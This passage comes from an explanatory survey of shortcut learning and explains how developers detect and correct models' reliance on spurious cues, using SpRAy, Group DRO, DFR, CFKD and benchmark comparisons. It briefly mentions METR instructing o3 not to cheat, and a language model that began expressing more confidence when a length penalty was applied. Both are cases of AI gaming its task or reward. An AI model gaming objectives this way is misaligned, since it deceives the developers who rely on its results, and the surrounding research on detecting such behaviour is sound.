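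5. A language model edits texts to remove the pattern while keeping the correct answer the same. The line of code confirms that the pattern has gone, and another language model checks that the correct answer has not changed.
6. If the edits clearly lower the probability that the classifier gives to the associated label, the pattern counts as one that the classifier uses.

The last two steps matter because a correlation in the data does not prove that a model relies on it. Ravuru and Srivastava tested this on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a classifier has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Their search produced ten patterns. Earlier researchers had already found two of them, shared words as a sign of implication and negation as a sign of contradiction. A classifier built on BERT relied on nine of the ten, and one built on RoBERTa,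 a newer language model, relied on six.

Neither BERT nor RoBERTa used the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, even though the odds of the associated label were ten times as high when it was present. Anyone who looked only at this correlation would have reported a shortcut that neither classifier had learned.

The procedure also found ten patterns in CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Six contained words for groups of people, although the search had no access to the dataset's labels for such groups. Together they covered six of the eight labelled groups, all but "male" and "female". Both classifiers appeared to use all ten patterns, but the edits often removed several at once. When Ravuru and Srivastava removed one pattern at a time, there was not enough evidence that BERT used one of the ten.

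An edit can also change something besides the pattern. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label. More basically, the method can find only cues that fit into a line of code, which rules out many differences of topic or style. On one part of a dataset of people's preferences between answers, none of 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical tests. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that this part may have contained no surface cues, or only cues that their code could not express.

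### Clustering explanations with SpRAy

Relevance heatmaps, like those that highlighted the metal token in the chest X-rays, can reveal a cue that nobody had thought of changing. But a few sensible heatmaps are only weak evidence that a model uses no unwanted cue. Delzer and Bender point out that the inspected images may not contain the cue. If 1% of images contain it, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them.

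SpRAy, short for spectral relevance analysis, therefore sorts the heatmaps before a person looks at them. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe these steps:

1. **Compute a heatmap for every image of interest.** The method, *layer-wise relevance propagation*, starts with the network's output and divides it among the units in the layer before, in proportion to what each contributed. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and received 2 from one unit and 1 from another, these get 4 and 2. The division continues back to the pixels, whose relevance scores add up to the original output.
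2. **Shrink the heatmaps to the same size.** This speeds up the later steps and makes them more robust.
3. **Build a similarity graph.** Each heatmap is a point, linked to the heatmaps most like it. The links can all have a weight of 1, or the weight between heatmaps hᵢ and hⱼ can be exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²), which is near 1 for very similar heatmaps and near 0 for very different ones. The constant σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
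4. **Find clusters in the graph.** Let W be the table of link weights and D a table with each point's total weight on its diagonal. *Spectral clustering* uses the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of L = D − W. The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of completely separate groups.
5. **Inspect the clusters.** A person looks at the images and heatmaps in each one and judges what the model was using.

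For example, suppose four heatmaps form two linked pairs, with a weight of 1 on each link. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, with one zero for each pair. Real clusters are rarely so separate. If a weak link of 0.1 joins the pairs, the eigenvalues become about 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1. Only one is now exactly zero, but the jump after the second eigenvalue still indicates two clusters. Lapuschkin and colleagues look for such jumps, called *eigengaps*.

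For the horse classifier that relied on a source tag, SpRAy found four clusters, including separate ones for tags in upright and wide pictures. It also led the researchers to the blue padding that a neural network used to recognise aeroplanes, which they had missed when inspecting heatmaps by hand for all 20 object classes. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which is better evidence than the cluster alone.

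Overlapping cues are harder to see because a heatmap may highlight the same pixels whether the network uses a digit's colour or its shape. Delzer and Bender explain that SpRAy can use relevance scores from deeper layers, where such cues are often easier to separate. People can't read these scores as pictures, but an algorithm can cluster them. In their example, half of the handwritten zeros were red and all other digits were white. SpRAy produced two clusters, one for zeros that the network recognised by colour and one for those it recognised by shape.

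*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) makes the inspection easier by plotting the heatmaps in two dimensions so that similar ones cluster together. Delzer and Bender found that these clusters can still be unreliable when the cue is complex or very few images lack it.

### Can explanations reveal an unsuspected cue?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) raise the main objection to explanation methods in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They argue that these methods can confirm a visible cue that someone already suspects but do not reliably reveal unsuspected ones.

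To test this, they needed models whose cues they knew. The models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays or recognised dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class, then added the same cue to new images that the model had not assigned to that class. If more than 85% of these images switched to the class, they called the model "spurious". If fewer than 10% switched, whichever cue and class they tested, they called it "normal".

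They compared heatmaps with a measure of visual similarity that is close to zero for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. In the bone-age task with the tag, four heatmap methods gave these results:

| Comparison | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Spurious model on images with the tag, compared with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag | 0.65–0.81 |
| Spurious and normal models, both on images without the tag | 0.35–0.75 |
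| Normal model on images with the tag, compared with the same ideal heatmap | 0.46–0.61 |

The first row shows that the heatmaps highlighted a visible cue when the model used it. The last row shows that they also tended to give false alarms, partly highlighting the tag for models that did not rely on it. All the heatmap methods performed poorly on the blur. A heatmap shows the location of the evidence a model used, so even a perfect one might highlight the background without showing that the blur was what mattered.

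The middle row represents a user who does not know the cue and sees only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not warn this user. The scores only partly support this conclusion. Three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity by the paper's rule of thumb, so their heatmaps did differ between the two models. But a user normally has only one model and could not make the comparison.

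An experiment with 200 people is more direct evidence. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and the researchers warned only some of them about possible cues. The median ratings were:

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
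|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people who had not been warned somewhat more doubtful about the spurious model, but not enough to reject it. Even among people who had been warned, only those who saw concept scores rejected it. These scores measure how much an output depends on a user-specified concept, so the method works only if someone has thought of the concept.

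#### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain evidence of an unknown cue even if people can't see it. They replaced the human user with a classifier. For each cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each type, then tested how accurately it could classify the remaining models. Guessing would be 50% accurate.

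On pictures of simple shapes, where the cue was a small square, a stripe or random noise, accuracy was 72–83% with heatmaps, 80–89% with influential training images and 71–74% with concepts. Explanations of images without the cue were often informative too. For images of the class associated with the cue, heatmaps gave 84–90% accuracy even when the cue was absent.

This is good evidence that the explanations contain useful information, but it does not fully answer the objection. The classifier had learned from models that relied on the same cue it later had to detect, whereas a developer facing an unknown cue has no such examples. Cardozo and colleagues accept that people often cannot perceive the information, and they call for new techniques to use it.

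SpRAy is a better counterexample to the strongest version of the objection, because it found the aeroplane padding, which nobody had suspected. Adebayo and colleagues did not test methods that cluster heatmaps. Their unwarned participants judged the explanations they were shown, while SpRAy compares heatmaps across a whole dataset, including the images that contain the cue. SpRAy's successes show that explanations can reveal an unsuspected cue, but not how often explanations miss one.

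### Using causal structure

Methods based on causal structure look for statistical patterns that would be unlikely without a confounder or some other unwanted path. The survey describes one by Karlsson and Krijthe, which looks for hidden confounders by comparing environments with different strengths of confounding.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that hospitals use a portable X-ray machine for 80% of patients in intensive care and 20% of other patients. Half of the intensive-care patients have pneumonia, compared with 10% of the others. Among patients in the same type of ward, the machine has no connection with the disease. At hospital A, 10% of patients are in intensive care, and at hospital B, 50% are:

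| Hospital | Scans from the portable machine | Pneumonia among patients with portable scans |
|---|---|---|
| A | 26% | 22% |
| B | 50% | 42% |

A developer with no record of the wards could still notice that the two columns rise together across many hospitals. If the columns would otherwise vary independently, this suggests that something hidden affects both the choice of machine and the disease.

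The same pattern can appear without a confounder if the disease affects the cue. Clinics with more skin cancer would tend to have both more lesions marked with surgical ink and a higher rate of cancer among the marked ones. The developer therefore has to know the direction of cause and effect before interpreting the pattern. Other methods in this family require a full causal graph with extra labels, or data from experiments in which someone has set the value of a variable. According to the survey, these requirements can limit the methods' practical use.

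### Combining methods: COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Each kind of evidence has gaps that another kind can fill. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, combined several kinds to examine networks like those that other researchers had reported as highly accurate.

Many of those networks had learned from two sources, one with only COVID-19 patients and one with only people without the disease. DeGrave and colleagues recreated this setup with 408 positive X-rays, mostly from scientific publications, and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital, so any systematic difference between the sources could serve as a cue. They made a second dataset from X-rays taken in and around Valencia, Spain, again taking the positive and negative scans from different collections.

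They started by testing each network on the dataset it had not been trained on. Networks trained on the first dataset lost half of their predictive performance, and those trained on the second also did badly. Simpler models had the same problem. The problem remained when the researchers counted a Spanish scan as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so infections that leave no trace in the lungs could not explain it.

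Heatmaps then suggested what the networks were using. They sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, as well as arrows, the edges of the picture and the outline of the heart. The researchers also trained generative networks to turn negative scans into ones that looked positive, and the reverse. These generative networks made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but also added or removed side markers and altered the borders. Their changes show which differences were available in the data, but not how much the diagnostic networks relied on each.

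The best evidence on whether the networks used these cues came from changing the cues directly. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers between COVID-19-positive and negative scans. A marker typical of positive scans raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one typical of negative scans lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the collarbone region to the top of the picture also raised the predicted odds, which suggests the networks used the patient's position.

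Patient position differed between positive and negative scans in a similar way in both datasets, so a network could use it and still do well on scans from the other source. The same could be true of a patient's sex, which networks could recognise in either dataset. Good results at a new hospital therefore do not prove that a network uses the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from genuine signs of disease. This is plausible, but they inferred the share rather than measuring it directly.

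*COVIDx*, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, had similar problems. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used "shortcut detectives", networks that each detect a particular cue. If a detective can separate positive from negative scans, its cue is available in the data. The detectives found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. The check is useful before training but covers only cues that someone has built a detective for.

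### Why a person usually has to decide

A detection method can establish that a model uses a cue, but whether the model should use it depends on the task. UNMASK's results on film reviews show how easily this judgement can go unnoticed in the procedure. In two collections of reviews labelled favourable or unfavourable, its search found words strongly correlated with the labels. Ravuru and Srivastava could test 13 of these patterns on a BERT classifier, and the procedure confirmed none of them as a shortcut. The edits made in these tests changed the probability of the associated label by less than 1 percentage point on average.

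Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because the task is about words that express an opinion. The edits had to preserve the review's sentiment, so the language model presumably replaced one unfavourable word with another, and a classifier that relied on such words would still give the same answer. The result therefore does not mean that the classifier ignored them. Requiring the edits to preserve sentiment meant deciding in advance that sentiment was the core feature. If the task had been to identify the film's genre, the edits would have had to preserve the genre instead, and the same words might have been a shortcut.

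The Rubber Ruler Test needs less judgement because the algorithms' own rules determine what is irrelevant. There are no such rules for recognising horses or pneumonia. Adebayo and colleagues say that domain expertise is ultimately necessary to decide whether a signal is spurious, and the survey describes it as natural for people to make the final decision. It also warns that people are often unwilling to check large numbers of examples, so a good method should give them a few clusters or patterns to check instead of thousands of images.

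Experts can also disagree or be wrong. DeGrave and colleagues treated the outline of the heart as suspicious partly because radiologists do not routinely use it to look for COVID-19, but a region that doctors overlook could contain a real sign of disease. Whether a cue is acceptable can depend on what the program is for. Even in "horse and rider", the most legitimate-looking cluster SpRAy found for horses, the rider may be reasonable evidence for sorting photographs of riding competitions but not for finding loose horses on a road.

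## Mitigation: how models are kept from using a known cue

A developer who doesn't want a model to use a cue can change the training data, the training procedure, the trained model, or the way people use the model. The methods at each point differ in what the developer has to know about the cue:

| Method | What it changes | What the developer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | Data | Someone who can label altered images; nothing about the cue |
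| Group DRO | Training | The cue's value for every training and validation example |
| Just Train Twice | Training | The cue's value for a validation set |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | Trained model | The cue's value for enough examples to fill every group equally |
| P-ClArC | Trained model | The cue's value for some examples of one class, with and without the cue |

### Changing the data

The simplest remedy is to remove the cue, for example by cropping the metal token out of a chest X-ray. If that is impossible, a developer can break the cue's correlation with the label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes methods that cut out the object in each picture and paste it onto arbitrary backgrounds. The survey groups these methods with splitting data into environments for invariant risk minimisation.

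Such edits require the developer to know the cue and how to change it. *Counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD) finds the changes automatically:

1. Train a classifier in the ordinary way.
2. For each image, use a generative model to make a small, realistic change that switches the classifier's answer.
3. Ask a "teacher", such as a human expert, whether the correct answer has changed too.
4. If it has not, add the altered image to the training data with its original label. Discard the other altered images.
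5. Train the classifier further on the enlarged dataset, and repeat if necessary.

Bender and colleagues give an example from CelebA, where few blond people are men. When the generative model alters a picture of a blond woman so that the classifier predicts "not blond", it sometimes produces a blond man. The hair is still blond, so the picture is added to the training data as another example from the smallest group.

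The developer can choose between versions of the classifier without group labels by comparing their *feedback accuracy*, the share of altered validation images for which the teacher agrees that the correct answer changed. CFKD can also work when a group has no training examples, because the altered images can supply them.

### Giving more weight to the worst group

*Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or Group DRO, keeps the original images but changes what training minimises. ERM minimises the average loss over all examples, so the largest groups dominate. Group DRO minimises

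the maximum, over all groups g, of the average loss on g

In practice, the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues gives each group a weight. It multiplies the weight by exp(η × the group's loss), where η is a step size, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The network's next update uses the losses multiplied by these weights. With invented losses and η = 0.5, one step on Waterbirds would look like this:

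| Group | Loss | Weight under ERM | Group DRO weight before | Group DRO weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Landbirds on water | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Waterbirds on land | 2.0 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

If the losses stayed the same, waterbirds on land would have 59% of the weight after a second step. As the network improves on them, their loss falls and the weight moves to other groups.

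The new objective is not enough by itself, because a large network can memorise every training image, which brings the loss close to zero in every group. With standard settings, Sagawa and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on CelebA with both ERM and Group DRO. With strong weight decay, which prevents memorisation, ERM reached 37.8% and Group DRO reached 86.7%.

They also found that small groups had a larger gap between training and test accuracy. To allow for this, they added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

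Sampling every group equally often is a simpler alternative to Group DRO. When the methods were tuned similarly, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.0%, compared with 91.4% for Group DRO and 63.7% for ERM. But it is less reliable. On MultiNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, its worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, compared with 77.7% for Group DRO and 66.4% for ERM.

### Just Train Twice

Recording the cue for every training example can be expensive. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a first model's mistakes as a substitute. They train a network briefly with ERM, collect the training examples it gets wrong in an "error set" E, and train a second network to minimise

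λ × (total loss on E) + (total loss on all other examples)

where λ is greater than 1. If the first network relies on the cue, its mistakes should include many examples where the cue misleads.

On Waterbirds, the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, which made up 19.1% of the set but only 1.2% of the training data. The published figures also imply that about half of the error set consisted of waterbirds on water, where the background predicts the correct label. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first network got these wrong because waterbirds are rare. Removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%.

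The method recovered much of Group DRO's advantage:

| Dataset | ERM | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

These are worst-group accuracies, and they depend on having group labels for the validation set. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average validation accuracy instead, Just Train Twice reached only 62.5% on Waterbirds.

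### Retraining the last layer

*Deep Feature Reweighting* (DFR) is based on the idea that a network may have learned the core feature without giving it enough weight. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on the usual test pictures but 94% when the birds were on a plain grey background. The network could recognise the birds, but the usual backgrounds outweighed this information in its predictions.

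The last layer of such a network multiplies each learned feature by a weight and adds the results. Suppose there are two features, bird and background, each 1 for water and −1 for land. If the bird has a weight of 1 and the background a weight of 2, a waterbird on land gets 1 − 2 = −1, and the network classifies it as a landbird. DFR keeps all the earlier layers fixed and retrains only the last one, on data with equal numbers from each group. The background doesn't predict the type of bird in this data, so its weight might fall to 0.1. The same picture would then get 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and the network would correctly classify it as a waterbird.

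Last-layer retraining is fast because its second stage is only a logistic regression. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) explains that the method needs a small dataset that the spurious feature does not affect. Kirichenko and colleagues found that it works considerably better if the network has not already trained on these examples.

DFR can't help if the core feature has not reached the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues tested networks on images that combined a digit with a photograph, like those Shah and colleagues used. The content of the photograph was hard to recover from the network when the digit matched the label in every training example, but not when there were a few exceptions. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (*Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, 2024) retrained a classifier on features from all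 layers rather than only the last, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

### Removing a direction from the representation

*Projective Class Artifact Compensation*, or P-ClArC, treats the cue as a direction in the network's internal representation. To estimate it, a developer can take images of one class and subtract the average representation of those without the cue from the average of those with it. Using a single class keeps the difference between the classes out of the result. The developer then scales the direction to length 1 and inserts an extra layer into the network:

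h(a) = (I − vvᵀ)a + vvᵀz

Here a is an image's representation, v is the cue's direction, I is the identity matrix and z is the average representation of images without the cue. The formula replaces the part of a that lies along v with the corresponding part of z.

Suppose a representation has two numbers, the first for the core feature and the second for the cue. With a = (3, 5), v = (0, 1) and z = (2, 1), the result is (3, 1). The core feature is unchanged, and the cue now has the value typical of an image without it. But if the developer wrongly estimates v as (0.6, 0.8), the result is (0.72, 1.96), and the core feature has dropped from 3 to 0.72.

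The developer may then train the later layers a little further. The projection applies to every image and class, so it can do harm when a feature is spurious for one class but relevant for another. *RR-ClArC*, a later version, trains the network further with a penalty on how strongly the output changes along v, instead of projecting the representation. The developer can restrict this penalty to certain classes.

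### Corrections during use

Some methods are applied only when the model is in use. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* includes methods that correct particular concepts in a model's internal reasoning or adapt a language model's prompt. These methods help when retraining is impossible, but a plain instruction may not be enough, as METR found when it told o3 not to cheat.

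### A comparison with very little data

Most of these methods' original tests had hundreds of examples in the small groups, or validation data with many exceptions to the spurious correlation. In their reproducibility study of April 2026, Delzer and Bender tested what happens without these advantages. They compared five methods on the same biased networks, all ResNet-18 models that had started from random weights:

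| Dataset | Task | Cue |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Is the small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Is the person blond? | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain breast cancer metastases? | Colour cast from the hospital |
| Follicles | Is the ovarian follicle at an early stage or growing? | Size |

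The first four datasets each had 800 training and 200 validation images. In the "symmetric" version, the cue matched the label in 98% of each class. In the "asymmetric" version, one class was split evenly between cue values, and 98% of the other class had the same value. In each class with a 98% majority, only 8 training and 2 validation images fell outside it. Follicles kept its natural proportions, with 1,507 images in total.

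Their main measure was *average group accuracy*, the mean of the accuracies on the four groups. With the true group labels, the results in per cent were:

| Dataset | Before | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
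| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Mean | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

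Delzer and Bender conclude that the three explanation-based methods (P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD) generally worked better than DFR and Group DRO. CFKD was the most consistent, with the highest score on six of the nine datasets.

Worst-group accuracy gives a less clear ranking. Averaged over the nine datasets, it was 22.3% before correction, 35.8% with DFR, 47.9% with P-ClArC, 48.4% with Group DRO, 60.5% with RR-ClArC and 63.4% with CFKD. On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD lowered it from 42.1% to 36.2%, while Group DRO raised it to 75.6%. Delzer and Bender could not find out why CFKD failed there, partly because judging altered tissue images takes expert knowledge.

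CFKD's lead warrants caution. Bender helped develop the method, and Delzer co-authored the 2025 paper on it. In this study, the teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which the other methods did not have, although they did receive group labels. A human expert could replace the network, but would have to judge about 4,000 images for a dataset of 1,000, because the study generated four altered images for each training and validation image.

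The conditions were also unfavourable to the two older methods, DFR and Group DRO. To give every method the same data, Delzer and Bender retrained DFR's last layer on images the network had already seen. Most datasets had only 32 of these, and the network usually classified them all correctly before retraining, which left almost no error to learn from. On Follicles, where DFR had 93 images per group, it came second. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it had to correct one that already fitted its training data.

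### Using labels from SpRAy

In practice, a developer often has no record of the cue. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the tests with groups they had found using SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps. They could not obtain usable labels for asymmetric Smiling, symmetric Camelyon17 or either version of Blond. For the other five datasets, average group accuracy with true labels and with SpRAy labels was:

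| Dataset | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 → 52.1 | 61.3 → 64.2 | 78.6 → 76.1 | 79.6 → 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 73.9 → 68.8 | 77.1 → 76.8 | 85.2 → 76.2 | 92.4 → 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 57.5 → 54.0 | 56.3 → 59.6 | 65.9 → 64.6 | 68.7 → 57.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 81.8 → 77.5 | 81.0 → 77.0 | 81.5 → 76.5 | 75.1 → 75.8 |
| Follicles | 82.7 → 76.1 | 79.2 → 73.5 | 76.6 → 78.3 | 79.8 → 68.8 |

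CFKD needs no group labels, so its scores did not change. It was the best method on four of these five datasets.

SpRAy's labels were nearly perfect for Squares, where the cue is simple, but much worse elsewhere. In symmetric Smiling, only 20% of the 30 images SpRAy assigned to one of the small groups had the right cue label. Fully automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups, so the researchers had to draw most of the boundaries by hand. They knew which cue to look for, an advantage that a developer facing an unknown cue would not have.

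Some of SpRAy's failures came from finding a cue other than the intended one. In Camelyon17, it grouped images by a black bar that happened to appear in only one class, and in Blond it often grouped them by background colour. A developer might want to correct for these cues too, but labels from those groupings would not help correct for the intended one.

### Why ordinary training sometimes does as well

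Delzer and Bender cite several benchmark studies with mixed results, in which empirical risk minimisation (ERM) sometimes matched or beat specialised methods. These results are compatible with Delzer and Bender's own findings, because the studies used different conditions, which affect how much there is to correct.

One difference is the number of exceptions. Most of Delzer and Bender's small groups had eight examples, whereas those in a 2021 benchmark by Koh and colleagues, which they cite, had hundreds. More exceptions make ordinary training more likely to produce a network that uses the core feature. The complexity of the cue also matters. On Blond, where gender is a complicated cue, the uncorrected networks did fairly well, and DFR, Group DRO and P-ClArC improved them by less than 2 points.

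Pretraining can also make a specialised method unnecessary. Delzer and Bender trained their networks from random weights. Rammohan and colleagues used an ordinary linear classifier on top of the largest pretrained DINOv2 model. It did slightly better on its worst Waterbirds group than Group DRO did with the much smaller ResNet-50.

The choice of settings also affects the comparison. On Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 60.0% with Sagawa and colleagues' standard settings and 72.6% when Liu and colleagues chose the settings by worst-group validation accuracy. Standardised benchmarks are meant to choose settings the same way for every method. Delzer and Bender chose their uncorrected networks by ordinary validation accuracy but most of the corrected ones by average group accuracy, so a small part of the improvement may come from the selection. This difference is unlikely to explain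 large gains, such as the rise from 51.1% to 94.5% on symmetric Squares.

Mitigation may therefore be useful despite the benchmark results, though the 2026 study doesn't show that it is always worthwhile. It seems most useful when exceptions to the cue are rare, the cue is easy to learn and no strong pretrained model is available.

### Choosing settings with two examples

Most methods require choosing settings, such as the layer where P-ClArC applies its projection. Validation data are a poor guide to these choices when they contain few examples that break the link between the cue and the label. If a small group has two validation images, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Classifying one more of them correctly raises the average accuracy across four groups by 12.5 points.

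If the validation set has only two images from a small group, a model with 30% accuracy on that group has a 9% chance of getting both right. If a developer tries 100 such models and their results are independent, about nine will get both right. Trying more models can therefore lead the developer to choose a worse one.

Delzer and Bender found that model selection was unreliable for P-ClArC on asymmetric Blond, where validation accuracy was highest with the projection at layer 1 but test accuracy was highest with it at layer 6. On Follicles, which has more data, the P-ClArC model they selected reached 76.6%, but estimating the cue's direction differently would have given 81.1%. Unreliable selection probably also explains why some scores rose when they replaced the true labels with labels from SpRAy.

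RR-ClArC has more settings than the other group-label methods in the study, and small changes to them could alter its results drastically. DFR and Group DRO needed little or no search over settings, so their results are less likely to depend on a lucky choice. This is a reason to use them when validation data are scarce, despite their lower average scores.

A moderate number of examples can be enough. Liu and colleagues cut the Waterbirds validation set to 119 images, a tenth of its size, and Just Train Twice still reached 86.9%. With a twentieth of the set, the score fell to 76.0%.

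### When removing one cue makes another worse

Real data often contain several cues. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) reported that reducing a model's reliance on one can increase its reliance on another. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, used a simple linear model to explain how errors from the second cue can increase. Each feature that points to the right answer adds the logarithm of its odds of being right to a total, so a feature that is right 90% of the time adds log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. A feature that points to the wrong answer subtracts its value instead, and the model is right if the total is positive.

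Suppose the task is to classify cars, and both the background and a nearby object are spurious. The car itself is right 90% of the time, the background 80% and the object 95%. For pictures in which the car points to the right answer, the totals are:

| Cues removed | Only the background misleads | Only the object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.75 | 0.64 | −2.13 |
| Background | 5.14 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
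| Object | 0.81 | 3.58 | 0.81 |
| Both | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |

When both cues are available, the background and the car together outweigh a misleading object. Removing only the background makes the model get those pictures wrong, even though the weight on the object has not changed. An increase in errors therefore does not prove that the model relies more on the object. Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty is a clearer case of real substitution, because the language model began to express more confidence instead of writing at length.

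Removing only the object is enough in this example, because the car outweighs the background. Alavi proves that in this model, removing another cue never lowers worst-group accuracy, and that the most efficient order starts with the strongest cue. Experiments with neural networks showed the same pattern of gains and losses, though the exact rule applies only to the linear model.

Methods that need group labels have a further problem when there are several cues, because each added cue multiplies the number of groups. Two labels and five two-valued cues make 64 groups, many of which may be empty. Bender and colleagues argue that CFKD avoids this by altering different features of the same image, but the 2026 comparison had only one designated cue per dataset. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* describes a method that replaces the last layer with several classifiers, each trained to counter a different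 shortcut.

Another option is to find out which cues the model needs correction for. *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal* (Zheng and Makar, 2022) starts with many recorded attributes and selects for correction those that meet two conditions. The attribute must still be related to the label when the other attributes are fixed, and the image must contain information about it beyond what the label and other attributes explain. For a model that diagnoses an eye disease caused by diabetes, camera quality could meet both conditions. A patient's sugar intake affects the disease but probably not the image directly, so the model needs no correction for it.

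Methods that edit images depend on the edits leaving the core feature intact. In Alavi's model, with the numbers above, editing away the object but not the background works if no more than 12.5% of the edits contain errors. Editing away both raises the limit to 50%. When Alavi's method could use the exact edits that the benchmarks allow, it beat methods that use group labels on Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, a dataset with two cues. With automatically generated edits, it did worse than with exact ones but still improved on ERM in five of six benchmarks.

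### Losing useful information

Mitigation often lowers accuracy on data like the training data. In Sagawa and colleagues' comparison, Group DRO reduced average accuracy from 97.0% to 93.5% on Waterbirds and from 94.9% to 92.9% on CelebA. Just Train Twice reduced average accuracy on CelebA from 95.6% to 88.0%.

On Waterbirds, this loss comes from imperfect learning, because the bird fully determines the label and a perfect bird classifier would not need the background. Better pretraining or more examples could therefore reduce the loss. If the core feature sometimes indicates the wrong label, even a perfect method will incur some loss.

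In the car example, if the three features err independently, the best rule follows the answer that at least two of them support, and it is right 96.7% of the time. Without the two cues, accuracy is 90%. In a new city where each cue is right only half the time, the three-feature rule would be right 70% of the time, while using the car alone would still give 90% accuracy.

The break-even point is 75%. If each cue is right more often than that where people use the model, removing both lowers average accuracy. A developer might still remove them to protect people in the small groups, or because nobody can predict how the cues will change.
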